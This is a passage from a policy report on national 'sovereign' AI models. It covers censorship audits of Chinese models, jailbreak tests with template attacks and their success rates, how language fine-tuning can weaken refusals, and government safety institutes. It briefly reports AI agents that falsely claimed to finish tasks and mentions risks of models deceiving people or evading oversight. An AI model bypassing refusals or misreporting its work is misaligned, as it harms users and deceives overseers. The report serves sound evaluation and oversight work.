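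These results may reflect both deliberate training or filtering by developers and slant absorbed from training text. Developers can make a model avoid a subject in every language, whereas absorbed slant will be strongest in the language where slanted text is common.

Chinese state media in training data can influence models even when their developers have no obligations to the Chinese government. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which researchers retrained a model on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text. The original model had described China as an autocracy, and the retrained one called it democratic. The researchers couldn't retrain closed American models, so they compared those models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. If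 language made no difference, the figure should be near 50%. A further audit, with 6,051 prompts about 37 countries, found the effect for other countries too.

### Telling ignorance from suppression

Pan and Xu flagged an answer as potentially censored if the model either refused or gave inaccurate information. Inaccuracy is weaker evidence of censorship, since a model can also be wrong because it never learned the facts. ChatGPT made this kind of mistake when it recommended contacting Yirenping, an organization that had closed, since nobody had a political reason to make it do so.

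The most direct evidence that a model is withholding information is an answer that appears and then vanishes, as DeepSeek's did. An auditor can also rephrase the question. If a model won't discuss a "strike" but explains "coordinated time off" in detail, it has the information. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and DeepSeek's reasoning often contains sensitive material that its final answer leaves out or rewords.

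When none of these is available, an auditor can use matched questions. If a model describes obscure labor disputes in France and Brazil but gives no information about a more prominent one in China, a lack of knowledge is probably not the reason. The auditor should also repeat each question many times, because a single refusal could be due to chance.

Auditors can find out where the suppression happens by comparing the downloaded model with the developer's app. As the China Media Project explains, a developer can't update a copy that someone else runs, and blocking newly sensitive keywords requires an internet connection. If the downloaded copy answers a question and the app doesn't, the cause is probably a filter in the app. If both refuse, the developer probably trained the refusal into the model. A government that builds on a Chinese open-weight model would inherit the trained refusals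 but not the app's filters.

Deliberate gaps in training data are harder to detect. China's standard calls for developers to filter all their training data and to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". A model trained this way may contain no information about a massacre or a banned book, in which case rephrasing the question won't help. An auditor would need to inspect the training data, which is possible for Switzerland's Apertus but not for most models.

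### Documented censorship and predicted risks

Freedom House gives its fullest account of sovereign AI in its 2025 review, which warns that models developed under authoritarian governments may censor criticism and marginalize minorities, that AI investment may make surveillance more effective, and that national AI could help wall off a country's internet. The review presents most of these as possibilities. The 2026 edition, which covers 38 countries instead of 72, has only one sentence on sovereign AI, about models reinforcing censorship by regimes such as Russia's and China's.

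The evidence for each country is uneven:

| Country | Documented | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| China | Content tests, refusals, deleted answers | Wider use of AI against protests |
| Vietnam | Rules requiring chatbots to follow the party line | Censorship in new state-backed models |
| Thailand | Harsh speech laws and a national model | Limits on royal criticism in the model |
| Russia and Belarus | Internet censorship and a joint AI plan | Models that repeat official positions |
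| Iran | Long shutdowns and a platform designed to work offline | Deeper isolation from the global internet |
| United Arab Emirates | A history of spyware and mass monitoring | More effective surveillance through AI |

The use of language models for surveillance is best documented in China. Li, in a commentary on the Harvard Kennedy School's website, reports that the state-owned data company GoLaxy launched a "social listening" system with DeepSeek in February 2025, and that local authorities were adding DeepSeek to their monitoring systems. The content rules may lead DeepSeek to refuse to tell a worker how to organize, but they do not stop an official from using it to find workers who are organizing.

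Freedom House is an advocacy group that bases its predictions on how governments have treated earlier technology. That is a sensible reason to expect a Thai or Belarusian model to censor, but an audit like Pan and Xu's would be much better evidence.

### The US order on neutral models

The United States also has a political condition for AI, but it applies to what the government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies purchase:

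- **Truth-seeking.** The model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model should be nonpartisan and should not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

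A supplier can meet the second principle partly by disclosing the instructions, specifications or test results behind its model. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke the terms and failed to fix the problem, the supplier pays for removing the model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

The White House budget office issued the implementing guidance in December 2025. Agencies must include the principles in new contracts for language models and, where practicable, add them to existing ones. They had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. At a minimum, they must obtain the supplier's acceptable use policy, documentation about the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. They can also ask for more, such as bias test results. The guidance relies on this paperwork and sets no pass mark like China's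 95% refusal rate.

The order applies to federal sales, which makes it quite different from censorship of the public. An American company can still offer private customers a model with any political slant, and citizens are free to use it. A company that dislikes the terms can give up federal sales. In China, a company can't lawfully offer the public a chatbot that doesn't meet the state's political conditions.

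Still, a purchasing rule can affect people who never use a government model. Developers save money by training one model for many customers, so a large buyer's preferences may influence the version everyone gets. This is an inference from the economics, not a documented effect of the order. The order also takes its examples from ideas associated with the political left, including critical race theory and systemic racism, so an official deciding whether an answer is "ideological" could easily apply the order more strictly to that side. Testing models with equivalent questions from the left and the right, and publishing the results, would reduce this risk.

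Democracies have adopted rules on public AI content too. In February 2026, India required companies to label AI-generated material. It also cut the time platforms have to remove content flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three, whether or not the content was made with AI. Vesteinsson notes that a platform with three hours is likely to remove lawful satire and journalism as well. In May 2026, authorities in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí arrested two online journalists under a law against AI-generated disinformation, even though the law exempts journalism. The journalists had reported on a video that accused the governor of corruption, and the governor said the video was made with AI. These rules restrict what people publish with AI more than what a model may say, but they are closer to censorship than the American order is.

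### Speech law, foreign bias and "cultural values"

States have a reasonable case for setting some content rules. Germany bans Holocaust denial, for example, and it would be odd if a company could avoid that law by using a chatbot. Countries may also need to correct bias in foreign models. Taiwan has reason to do so, because the American models in the Fortune report were more favorable to China's leaders when they answered in Chinese. Its own trial model once gave China's National Day as Taiwan's. A model can also fail people because it lacks knowledge of local conditions, as ChatGPT did when it gave Chinese workers poor advice.

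Just Security accepts that a model should reflect local culture but warns that governments can use culture to justify censorship. Reflecting culture and censoring speech are easy to confuse. In Qatar, FanarGuard's developers listed secularism and blasphemy laws as cultural topics alongside divorce. A ruling party can likewise describe criticism of itself as an offense against national tradition.

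One way to distinguish cultural corrections from political censorship is to ask whom a rule protects. Stopping a model from insulting a religion or getting a holiday wrong mainly benefits its users, while a rule against harming the "national image" mainly protects officials, who can decide that a report of corruption harms it. Auditors can test for political censorship by asking the same questions about the model's home government and a foreign one. If a model explains how police in another country suppressed a strike but won't discuss a similar case at home, cultural norms about strikes don't explain the refusal.

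Publishing the rules helps outsiders run such tests but doesn't make the rules fair. China publishes its list of risks and its pass marks, which is more than most governments in this report do, but the list includes harm to the national image as a safety failure. Users have more protection if a chatbot must disclose what it left out and an independent court can strike down the rule behind the omission.

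## Controlled tests of cultural fit and resistance to misuse

Chinese developers have to test whether their chatbots give acceptable political answers. Separately, researchers have tested how well national models answer questions about their own countries and how often they comply with harmful requests. The results help test the fourth prediction, that national models will resist misuse less well than comparable commercial ones unless safeguards come from a base model or are required by law.

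### Exam questions in six languages

Chae and colleagues tested ten models in Chinese, English, French, Korean, Norwegian and Thai. They collected 787 multiple-choice questions, between 100 and 227 per language, from sources such as naturalization tests, school exams and civil service exams. They asked each model every question five times and averaged the scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama3-8B were the American baselines.

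| Language | Domestic or regional model | Its accuracy | GPT-4o | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 85.3% | 81.7% | 45.9% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% | 81.9% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 71.7% | 87.6% | 37.9% |
| Thai | Typhoon (the Thai company SCBX) | 45.8% | 72.7% | 47.1% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 (the research center AI Sweden) | 61.4% | 95.1% | 62.4% |

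Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o in its own language. GPT-4o led by 16 points in Korean and 27 in Thai. The Thai gap is partly due to size, since Typhoon has only 8 billion parameters. Llama3-8B is a fairer comparison because the Thai and Nordic developers adapted their models from Llama 3, and it scored slightly higher than both models. But Naver's model came second to GPT-4o in Korean, 14 points ahead of the next best model, so local training can help if a developer does enough of it.

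Some of the Thai questions were about mathematics and science, which have little to do with culture. With those questions removed, GPT-4o scored 79.1%, Llama3-8B 53.7% and Typhoon 50.9%, the same order as before.

On average, models scored 77.3% in their home language and 65.0% in the others. A gap at least this big would appear about one time in nine even if there were no real home advantage (p = 0.108). There were only ten home scores, and two of them came from American models on an English citizenship test in which every model scored at least 83%.

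### Native speakers' ratings

Fifteen native speakers then rated longer answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Three raters came from each of the United States, France and South Korea, and two from each of China, Thailand and Norway. They read answers to questions about manners, taboos, traditions and food, and stories that continued an excerpt from a famous national novel.

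Naver's model did better here than in the exams. For cultural fit in Korean, it scored 4.3 on the questions, below GPT-4o's 4.8, but 4.7 on the stories, above GPT-4o's 4.3. The Thai training also had a benefit that did not show up in the exams. The judges gave Typhoon 3.0 for the fluency of its Thai and Llama3-8B 1.0, although Typhoon's answers were slightly less relevant. The Nordic model scored 1.8 for cultural fit in Norwegian, while GPT-4o scored 5.0. A Swedish center built the Nordic model, but the researchers did not test it in Swedish, so this result may understate how useful it is in Sweden.

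Some mistakes were basic. Naver's model and LG's Exaone both suggested traditional dress for guests at a Korean wedding, though guests don't usually wear it. Still, two or three people can't represent a country, and their agreement with one another was only fair to moderate.

### 750 attacks on each model

For the safety test, Chae and colleagues chose ten harmful requests, two each on crime, exploitation or abuse, hate speech, self-harm, and sensitive history. They put each request into 75 ready-made templates designed to get past a model's refusals, which produced 750 outputs per model. They also tried each request once without a template.

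| Model | Developer | Plain requests that worked (of 10) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Meta | 1 | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Meta | 0 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba | 0 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | SCBX | 1 | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG AI Research | 1 | 36.5% |
| Mistral-123B | Mistral | 2 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | 0 | 61.5% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | AI Sweden | 5 | 70.8% |
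| Ministral-8B | Mistral | 2 | 73.6% |

Among the small models, Meta's had by far the lowest rate, and the others ranged from about 32% to 73.6%. Chae and colleagues attribute the higher rates to smaller companies with a strong domestic presence but limited global reach. This description doesn't fit Alibaba very well, and Alibaba's larger model did much worse than its small one. A simpler explanation, that Meta put more work into refusals than the others did, fits the results about as well. The test did not include GPT-4o or HyperClovaX, so it can't show whether the best Korean model in the exams was also the safest.

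### How training for a language can weaken refusals

The comparison between Llama3-8B and the two models adapted from Llama 3 is the strongest part of the design. Mistral's and Meta's models differ in data, methods and safety training, any of which could explain the gap between them. The Thai, Nordic and Meta models have the same architecture, size and much of the same training, so the differences between them come mostly from what the Thai and Nordic developers added or left out. The attack success rate of Typhoon, the Thai model, was about twice Llama's, and the Nordic model's was four and a half times Llama's.

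A model stores its refusals in the same parameters as its grammar and its facts. When developers continue training on Thai text, they adjust those parameters to predict Thai better, and nothing in that goal penalizes a change that also weakens a refusal. Fine-tuning can do further damage, because most of the examples pair a request with a helpful answer. The model then sees thousands of cases of complying and few or none of declining. Developers can counter this by mixing safety examples into the training:

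total loss = loss on new-language data + α × loss on safety examples

The loss measures how far the model's output is from the training examples, and α sets how much the safety examples count. A developer who leaves out safety examples has set α to zero, perhaps without realizing it. Chae and colleagues cite earlier research that found models became less safe even when developers did not intend it.

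Refusals can also fail in a new language even when training has not damaged them. *SalamahBench* points out that a model that learned to refuse mainly in English may answer the same request in another language. More training in that language could fix this if it includes refusals.

The Llama3-8B in the experiment is Meta's chat version, which has safety training. Chae and colleagues don't specify whether the Thai and Nordic developers started from that version or from the base model, which lacks that training. If they started from the base model, they failed to add refusals rather than erasing Meta's. A citizen using the model faces the same risk either way, but the remedy is to preserve Meta's safety training in the first case and to add safety training in the second.

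### How far ten requests can go

The test used only ten requests, and the 75 versions of each request are not independent tests. Typhoon produced 138 more harmful outputs than Llama3-8B, which is fewer than the 150 attacks based on two requests. The whole gap could therefore come from two requests that Llama usually refused and Typhoon usually didn't. The Nordic model's 414 extra harmful outputs exceed the number of attacks based on five requests, so its weakness is much harder to attribute to just a few requests.

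The results also depend on which requests were chosen. One of the ten asks for an argument that colonialism was a positive force in history, which a teacher might reasonably want for a class debate. The published requests are in English, so the experiment doesn't show how Typhoon responds to a harmful request in Thai, the language most of its users would write in.

All the models date from 2024, most have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers used only one method of attack. They note that other methods, such as attacks spread over several messages, might change the ranking. The experiment also doesn't measure dangerous abilities, because an attack counts as a success even if a small model's explanation of a weapon is wrong. It doesn't measure alignment either, since none of the models had a task to carry out, an operator to deceive or a shutdown to resist.

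### A larger test in Thai

*ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with adapted ones on a larger scale. It tested 24 models, including newer versions of Typhoon and two versions of Singapore's SEA-LION, with 1,954 malicious prompts in Thai. About half the prompts were translations of general English ones, and the rest drew on Thai culture and society.

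Ukarapol and colleagues found that some models adapted for Thai or for Southeast Asian languages were safer than their base models, and others were less safe. They suspect that the difference depends on the quality of the added data and on whether developers included safety examples. This supports the mechanism behind the earlier result but not the idea that national models must lose their safeguards. The closed commercial models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, did well. Most open models did worse, though SeaLLMs-v3, a 7-billion-parameter Southeast Asian model, came close to the commercial ones.

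The researchers work for companies in the group that builds Typhoon, and their prompts may favor it. About 19% of the prompts come from a dataset that Typhoon's developers had already used to train Typhoon 2 for safety, and a model should do better on prompts it was trained on. The test also contains no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Two AI models graded the answers and ranked the 24 models almost identically, but both graders could make the same mistakes.

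Prompts about Thai subjects got past the models' safeguards more often than general ones. This is a good argument for local safety work, since a company in California is unlikely to know Thai slurs or how Thai scams usually work. But the researchers also count content that risks offending the monarchy as a harm, so a small part of each score measures how well a model follows Thailand's speech rules. They left 65 prompts on that subject out of the public dataset to comply with Thai regulations.

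### Conflicting results in Arabic

National models are not always weaker than commercial ones. In the human-graded test by Abed and colleagues, Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, a small model with 7 billion parameters, gave safe answers to 58% of the prompts, compared with 54% for GPT-4o, a leading American model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave safe answers to 68%.

There are reasons to discount ALLaM's result somewhat. One of the researchers, M Saiful Bari, appears to be the lead author of the original report on ALLaM. A quarter of the prompts concern Islamic and Arab culture, where an Arabic model should have an advantage, while fewer than 6% concern weapons. ALLaM also gave unsafe answers to 70% of attacks that hid a request inside a story or role. An older Emirati model, the 30-billion-parameter Jais, gave safe answers to only 26% of undisguised requests.

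*ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) reports much more reassuring results. It tested seven models on 500 harmful prompts in Arabic dialects. Qatar's Fanar 2 gave unsafe answers to 1% of them, compared with 4.6% for GPT-4o-mini, the worst of the seven. The paper concludes that adapting a model for Arabic does not necessarily weaken its safeguards.

Two differences in method probably explain much of the gap between 1% and the much higher rates that Abed and colleagues found. Their testers tried many approaches to each subject and recorded the most effective one, so their set consists largely of prompts that had already worked. They also used human graders, and GPT-4o caught only about 22% of the answers those graders marked unsafe. GPT-5.2 graded the dialect test and agreed with a human on 78% of a sample, so a difference of three or four points between models may mean little.

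*SalamahBench* tested Fanar 2, ALLaM 2 and Karnak 1 on 8,270 harmful prompts, each in standard Arabic and in five regional varieties. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across varieties, but a model's score in standard Arabic did not predict whether it would become safer or less safe in a dialect, or by how much. A ministry that tested its assistant only in standard Arabic would therefore learn little about how it responds to citizens who write in dialect. The prompts include a category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which the Gulf builders published no separate scores.

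It would be easy to assume that developers give up safety to get cultural fit. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) offers a little evidence against this. It scores four Gulf models on both, and the order is the same:

| Model | Culture | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 2, 70 billion parameters | 82.0 | 90.2 |
| Fanar 1, 9 billion | 72.8 | 88.5 |
| Jais 2, 8 billion | 71.2 | 87.6 |
| ALLaM, 7 billion | 63.9 | 84.1 |

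The simplest explanation is that larger or better-made models do well on most tests. Four models are too few to prove that, but a trade-off between cultural fit and resistance to misuse should have produced a different order.

Developers' own figures mostly show progress. *Jais 3* reports refusal rates 3 to 5 points higher than Jais 2's, and Abbas and colleagues score Fanar about 2 points above Google's Gemma 3 on overall safety. But these figures depend heavily on how answers are graded. *Jais 2* reports that its team reworded one grading question after finding that many answers marked unsafe were harmless.

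### Apertus and its newer version

Switzerland's Apertus is a useful case because its developers trained it from scratch, so it inherited no refusals from an earlier model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports attack success rates by language for eight open models. Two of them, labeled Ap-8B and Ap-70B, are almost certainly Apertus, since the names and sizes match. The simple average over nine languages, including Albanian and Bulgarian, is 11.5% for the smaller model and 14.9% for the larger, compared with 6.4% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, 4.9% for Google's Gemma and 0.3% for Alibaba's Qwen.

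So far this fits the fourth prediction. But a newer 8-billion-parameter version, Ap1.5-8B, averages about 2.5%, better than Llama and Gemma. In Bulgarian, the rate fell from 10.1% to 1.1%. The American open model Olmo, which is not a national project, had the highest average of the eight at 16.1%. The weakness of the first Apertus models may reflect how much safety training the team had done more than who paid for it. The newer version's improvement also suggests that a public project can catch up within one generation.

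Developers who can't retrain a model may put a filter in front of it instead, but filters also work worse in some languages than in others. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested filters in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety had an F1 score for recognizing harmful prompts of 57.5 out of 100 in English, 36.1 in Thai and 21.2 in Burmese. A government that buys a national model because foreign ones handle its language badly could end up protecting that model with a foreign filter that has the same weakness.

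### Thomson's public constitution

The Thomson project shows most clearly how changing a model's values can damage its safeguards. Thomson Reuters, an information company, worked with partners including Imperial College London to develop the models for legal, tax and news work, starting from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5. No state commissioned them, but *Thomson* presents the method as a blueprint for many kinds of institution. The team estimates that the last training run for its larger model cost under $450,000. The whole project cost about $40 million, mostly for reusable research and infrastructure.

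The team wanted to replace Qwen's answers on contested political subjects with answers that follow the project's open constitution, the Public AI Constitution. It did so in several steps:

1. **Finding the behavior.** The team gave the model one set of prompts that trigger the unwanted behavior and another that does not. It then compared the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v.
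2. **Editing the weights.** The team changed the weights to remove part of that direction from the model's internal signals.
3. **Training on pairs.** Experts and other AI models rewrote Qwen's answers to fit the constitution, and the team trained the model to prefer the rewritten versions.
4. **Adding knowledge and skills.** The team trained the model further on professional text and on tasks that use tools.
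5. **Rewarding constitutional answers.** Experts listed contested issues in more than 100 countries, such as Thailand's marriage equality law. The team turned these into rules and hostile questions, and rewarded answers that followed the rules. A model lost points for refusing to discuss an issue just because it was sensitive.

In its standard form, the edit in the second step is:

new signal = old signal − λ (v · old signal) v

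The dot product measures how much of the unwanted direction the signal contains, and λ sets how much of it to remove. The team replaced the last v with a vector that removes the same amount but puts more of the correction where it should least affect the model's other answers. For the same amount of political change, this version disturbed the model's other behavior 51% to 80% less than the standard edit.

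The team measured the large model at three points, all with the model reasoning before it answered:

| Measure | Original Qwen3.5 | After step 3 | Finished Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5% | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| All safety tests passed | 95.9% | 78.8% | 93.4% |
| Tests of harmful content and misuse passed | 93.4% | 74.8% | 91.2% |

The edit made the model less likely to evade political questions, but the share of failed safety tests rose from about 4% to 21%. Later training reversed most of that increase. Safety fell less in the team's smaller model, where the pass rate dropped from 89.2% to 87.7% and ended at 89.1%. A likely reason for the decline, though this is an inference, is that the model represents evading a political question and refusing a dangerous one in partly similar ways, so reducing evasion also weakens refusal.

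A government that builds on a Chinese open-weight model may want to remove its political slant. Unless it tests for misuse after each change, it could fix the answers about Taiwan but release a model that gives more help to criminals.

The safety test had 11,167 cases, far more than most, but the same AI model, GLM-5.2, wrote many of the prompts and graded all the answers. The team did not check the grades against human judgments or include attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and it warns against treating the results as a general safety certificate. It also writes that alignment to the constitution "remains an aspiration". Most of what the team measured here, too, is political balance and safe answers, and a model could score perfectly on both while still hiding its mistakes from its operator.

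*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a version for states, with Denmark as its example. A national program would draft a constitution with input from different groups, test a model against it, gather criticism and revise the text repeatedly. *Living constitutions* argues that such a program has democratic legitimacy that a company cannot claim. This is plausible for Denmark, but it depends on whether citizens can change the text against the government's wishes.

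### Products and the wishes of buyers

These tests show that adapting a model can weaken its refusals, that safety examples can protect them, and that results in one language don't reliably carry over to another. A ministry choosing between two finished models could use such results directly.

Controlled tests show much less about what governments asked for. Many of the models that Chae and colleagues call sovereign were built by companies for their own customers, so they may have had no government buyer. When a government did pay for a model, poor results could mean that it never asked for safety, or that it asked and the developer did poor work. A model that does well may have inherited its refusals from the model it was built on, as Fanar probably did in part from Google's Gemma.

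A model's safeguards are only loosely connected to what its government buyer wanted. In India, for example, Sarvam and BharatGen made opposite choices about safeguards under the same government call. A researcher who tested only Sarvam's model might conclude that India had demanded safeguards, while one who tested only BharatGen's might conclude that India didn't care about them. To find out what a buyer wanted, researchers need the contract, the tests the model had to pass before the developer got paid, and some record of what happened when a model failed them.

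## Safety tests and legal duties before release

A state can demand safety through a contract, a law that binds every developer, or tests by a safety institute before a model's public release. China requires tests before launch, but they mostly cover what chatbots may say. South Korea and the European Union have safety laws, but their strictest duties for models start at amounts of computing that most national models don't reach. The safety institutes of South Korea, India, Japan and Singapore can test a national model, but none can stop its release.

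### South Korea's 42 evaluations

The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024. Its *AI Safety Assessment* covers models that could deceive people, get around human oversight, copy themselves without permission, or help people make chemical or biological weapons. Few of the funding terms for national models mention any of these risks.

By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none of them before release, according to science ministry figures in Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* Korea had no legal channel for the government to receive and inspect a model before release. Outsiders learned little from the tests. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (이, 2026) reported that the institute tested the 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026, then published a list of their names and the kinds of test it had run.

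The ministry replied that governments rarely publish evaluations of commercial models. It counted two by the UK, both joint projects with the United States, and none by Japan, Singapore or the EU. That count looks low, because Money Today also describes a British report on an OpenAI model. The UK's institute received the model before its release, and the model completed a simulated 32-stage attack on a company network in two of ten attempts.

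Korea's ministry did not say whether it would adopt advance testing like that proposed in the United States, where officials and companies were discussing up to 30 days of government access before release. The American proposal might exempt open-weight models. If Korea copied that exemption, its tests would probably not cover its own national models, because the ministry rewarded teams that promised to release theirs on open-source terms.

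The national models faced one official safety test. In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), a November interview, AI Safety Institute director Kim Myung-joo said the institute had carried out the safety evaluation for the national model project. That test was worth perhaps 2 points in 100, and the institute could not block the release of a model that did badly. Kim said that companies and the government use the institute's evidence to decide whether to release a model or restrict its functions. The institute had also joined checks at Kakao and the National Assembly before they deployed AI, which suggests that early testing is possible when the other party agrees.

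The tests may not have been very deep. 김 reported in October that the institute had six technical evaluators and five servers for running models. Testing 42 models in 16 months means starting a new one about every 12 days. A team that small could run prepared questions at this pace, but seriously testing whether a model can break into a network or hides its aims takes much longer.

### The Kanana test

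Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 is the only Korean model for which the institute has published results by name. The institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body, tested the model, and the ministry announced the results on December 29, 2025. The testers used Korean evaluation tools and compared Kanana with the foreign models Llama 3.1, from Meta, and Mistral 0.3. MLex reported that Kanana scored higher than both on various safety benchmarks but did not give the scores.

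Both foreign models were well over a year old by then. In the tests by Chae and colleagues, small Mistral models were also among the easiest to jailbreak, so beating one of them is a modest achievement. A comparison with a current commercial model would have been more useful to a ministry deciding whether Kanana was safe enough to use. Kanana also came from outside the national project, because the ministry had rejected Kakao's team when it chose developers.

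Kakao published more detailed figures for two newer and smaller models in August 2026. Its 1.3-billion-parameter Kanana-2 scored 0.70, compared with 0.68 for Google's Gemma and 0.58 for Alibaba's Qwen, according to Open Source For You's *Kanana-2 Outscores Gemma And Qwen On AI Safety*. The 3-billion-parameter version also scored 0.70, compared with 0.66 for Gemma and 0.62 for Qwen. Kakao ran the evaluation itself on AssurAI, a benchmark it had developed with TTA and the university KAIST in a ministry project. Edaily describes AssurAI as a test of harmfulness and bias that reflects Korean society. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's lead of 0.02 over Gemma is small, especially given Kakao's role in developing the benchmark.

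A Korean benchmark is still worth having because, as Kim pointed out, the same model can get different safety results in Korean and English. The Arabic and Thai tests also suggest that results vary by language. Someone other than the developer should run the benchmark.

### The AI Basic Act

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, the science ministry sets up the safety institute. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judged the government's preparations during 2025 insufficient.

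The Act places its main safety duties on developers of the most powerful systems. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the science minister. The duties apply to systems trained with a total of at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The decree that set this threshold also limits the duties to systems that use the most advanced technology and pose a broad, serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights.

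The chips that the ministry supplies are too few to get a national model there quickly. Suppose a team trains without a break for six months on 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, about what the ministry promised each team. A B200 can do roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at a common training precision, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that:

1,000 chips × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 1.57 × 10⁷ seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

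This is about a seventh of the threshold. At that rate the team would need three and a half years to reach it. A team could reach it sooner by using its own chips or lower precision, but nothing in the public record suggests that any of them has. All four models in the second round made the American research group Epoch AI's list of notable models, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). The list reflects a model's importance, and a model can be notable with far less compute than the Act's threshold.

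The ministry's planned frontier program would use 10,000 newer chips. Even if each were no faster than a B200, together they would do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in six months, so the program's first large model could be the first state-funded Korean model subject to these duties. The ministry would then receive safety reports from a company in which the state owns shares.

Some other duties depend on how an organization uses AI, regardless of compute. "High-impact" uses, which include medical care, hiring and some decisions about public services, require risk management, human oversight and explanations. When state bodies buy high-impact products, they must give priority to those that have been assessed for their effects on people's basic rights. This brings some safety considerations into purchasing, but it is weaker than making the assessment a condition of purchase. The Act does not cover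 AI that the state uses only for defense or national security.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These duties apply when a provider puts a model on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU. A government program is not exempt just because it is public.

| Kind of model | What the provider must do |
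|---|---|
| General-purpose, below the systemic-risk threshold | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| The same, released as free and open source | Have a copyright policy and publish the summary |
| Above the systemic-risk threshold, open or closed | All four duties in the first row, plus adversarial testing, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity |

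The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Korea's threshold. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers equally dangerous.

Switzerland's Apertus shows how close a national model can come. For an ordinary language model, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. The larger Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

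6 × (70 × 10⁹ parameters) × (15 × 10¹² tokens) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Apertus's training compute is 63% of the EU threshold and about 6% of the Korean one. The same model trained on 24 trillion tokens would have exceeded the EU threshold. Because Apertus is open source and below that threshold, the EU AI Act requires only a copyright policy and a training data summary from its developers, who had already done unusually thorough work in both areas. The Act does not require them to test whether Apertus helps with cyberattacks, although they did run some safety tests.

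For models above the threshold, EU law comes much closer to covering the safety properties missing from most purchases. A voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply, lists four systemic risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. Testing for loss of control would cover part of alignment. Providers do not need permission to release a model, but the EU's AI Office can evaluate models and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

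Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Adapting Llama to a new language usually takes far less. Such an adaptation can weaken the model's refusals, as may have happened with AI Sweden's Nordic model, but the developer would have no duty to check for this.

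The Act also excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever makes them. It would not cover a system that Mistral built only for the French armed forces, but Mistral still owes the general duties for a model it sells to businesses, even if those forces use it too. A police force or welfare office could not claim the exemption just by calling its assistant a security tool, because the Act still covers systems that also have civilian uses.

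### The institutes of India, Japan and Singapore

India announced its safety institute on January 30, 2025, the same day the IndiaAI Mission invited proposals for national models. The institute is part of the mission's branch for safe and trusted AI, and it assigns projects to universities and other partners. The government decided that the institute should work on standards and identify risks rather than regulate. The institute did not prevent BharatGen from releasing Param2 without guardrails, and there is no public record of it testing that model or Sarvam's.

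Japan's AI Safety Institute was established in February 2024 and had about 23 staff early on. It is part of an agency under the economy ministry. The ministry also pays for computing for Japanese developers through its GENIAC program. The institute mostly helps others run tests. It published a guide to what a safety evaluation should cover (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025), and its task force reported in April 2026 on an environment for running such evaluations. This work could help ministries write contracts, but they are not required to use it.

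Singapore based its institute at Nanyang Technological University, with funding of S$10 million a year. The institute works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body that regulates the industry and helps run the program behind SEA-LION. In late 2024 the authority held a public exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tried to provoke biased answers from SEA-LION and from models by Anthropic, Cohere and Meta. Governments rarely test their own national models openly alongside foreign ones. However, the exercise tested for cultural bias, so it provides little evidence about misuse.

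The institutes of Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK have also jointly tested models from Google and Mistral, according to MLex's *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks*. In 2026, South Korea and Singapore tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work. Some agents that did their tasks well still handled data unsafely, and some reported finishing a job without using the necessary tools. An agent that falsely reports success is a problem for any ministry, but the report identified the models only as A, B and C, so buyers could not tell which ones to avoid.

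| Country | Power to stop a release | Public test of a national model | Does the funding body also oversee the tester? |
|---|---|---|---|
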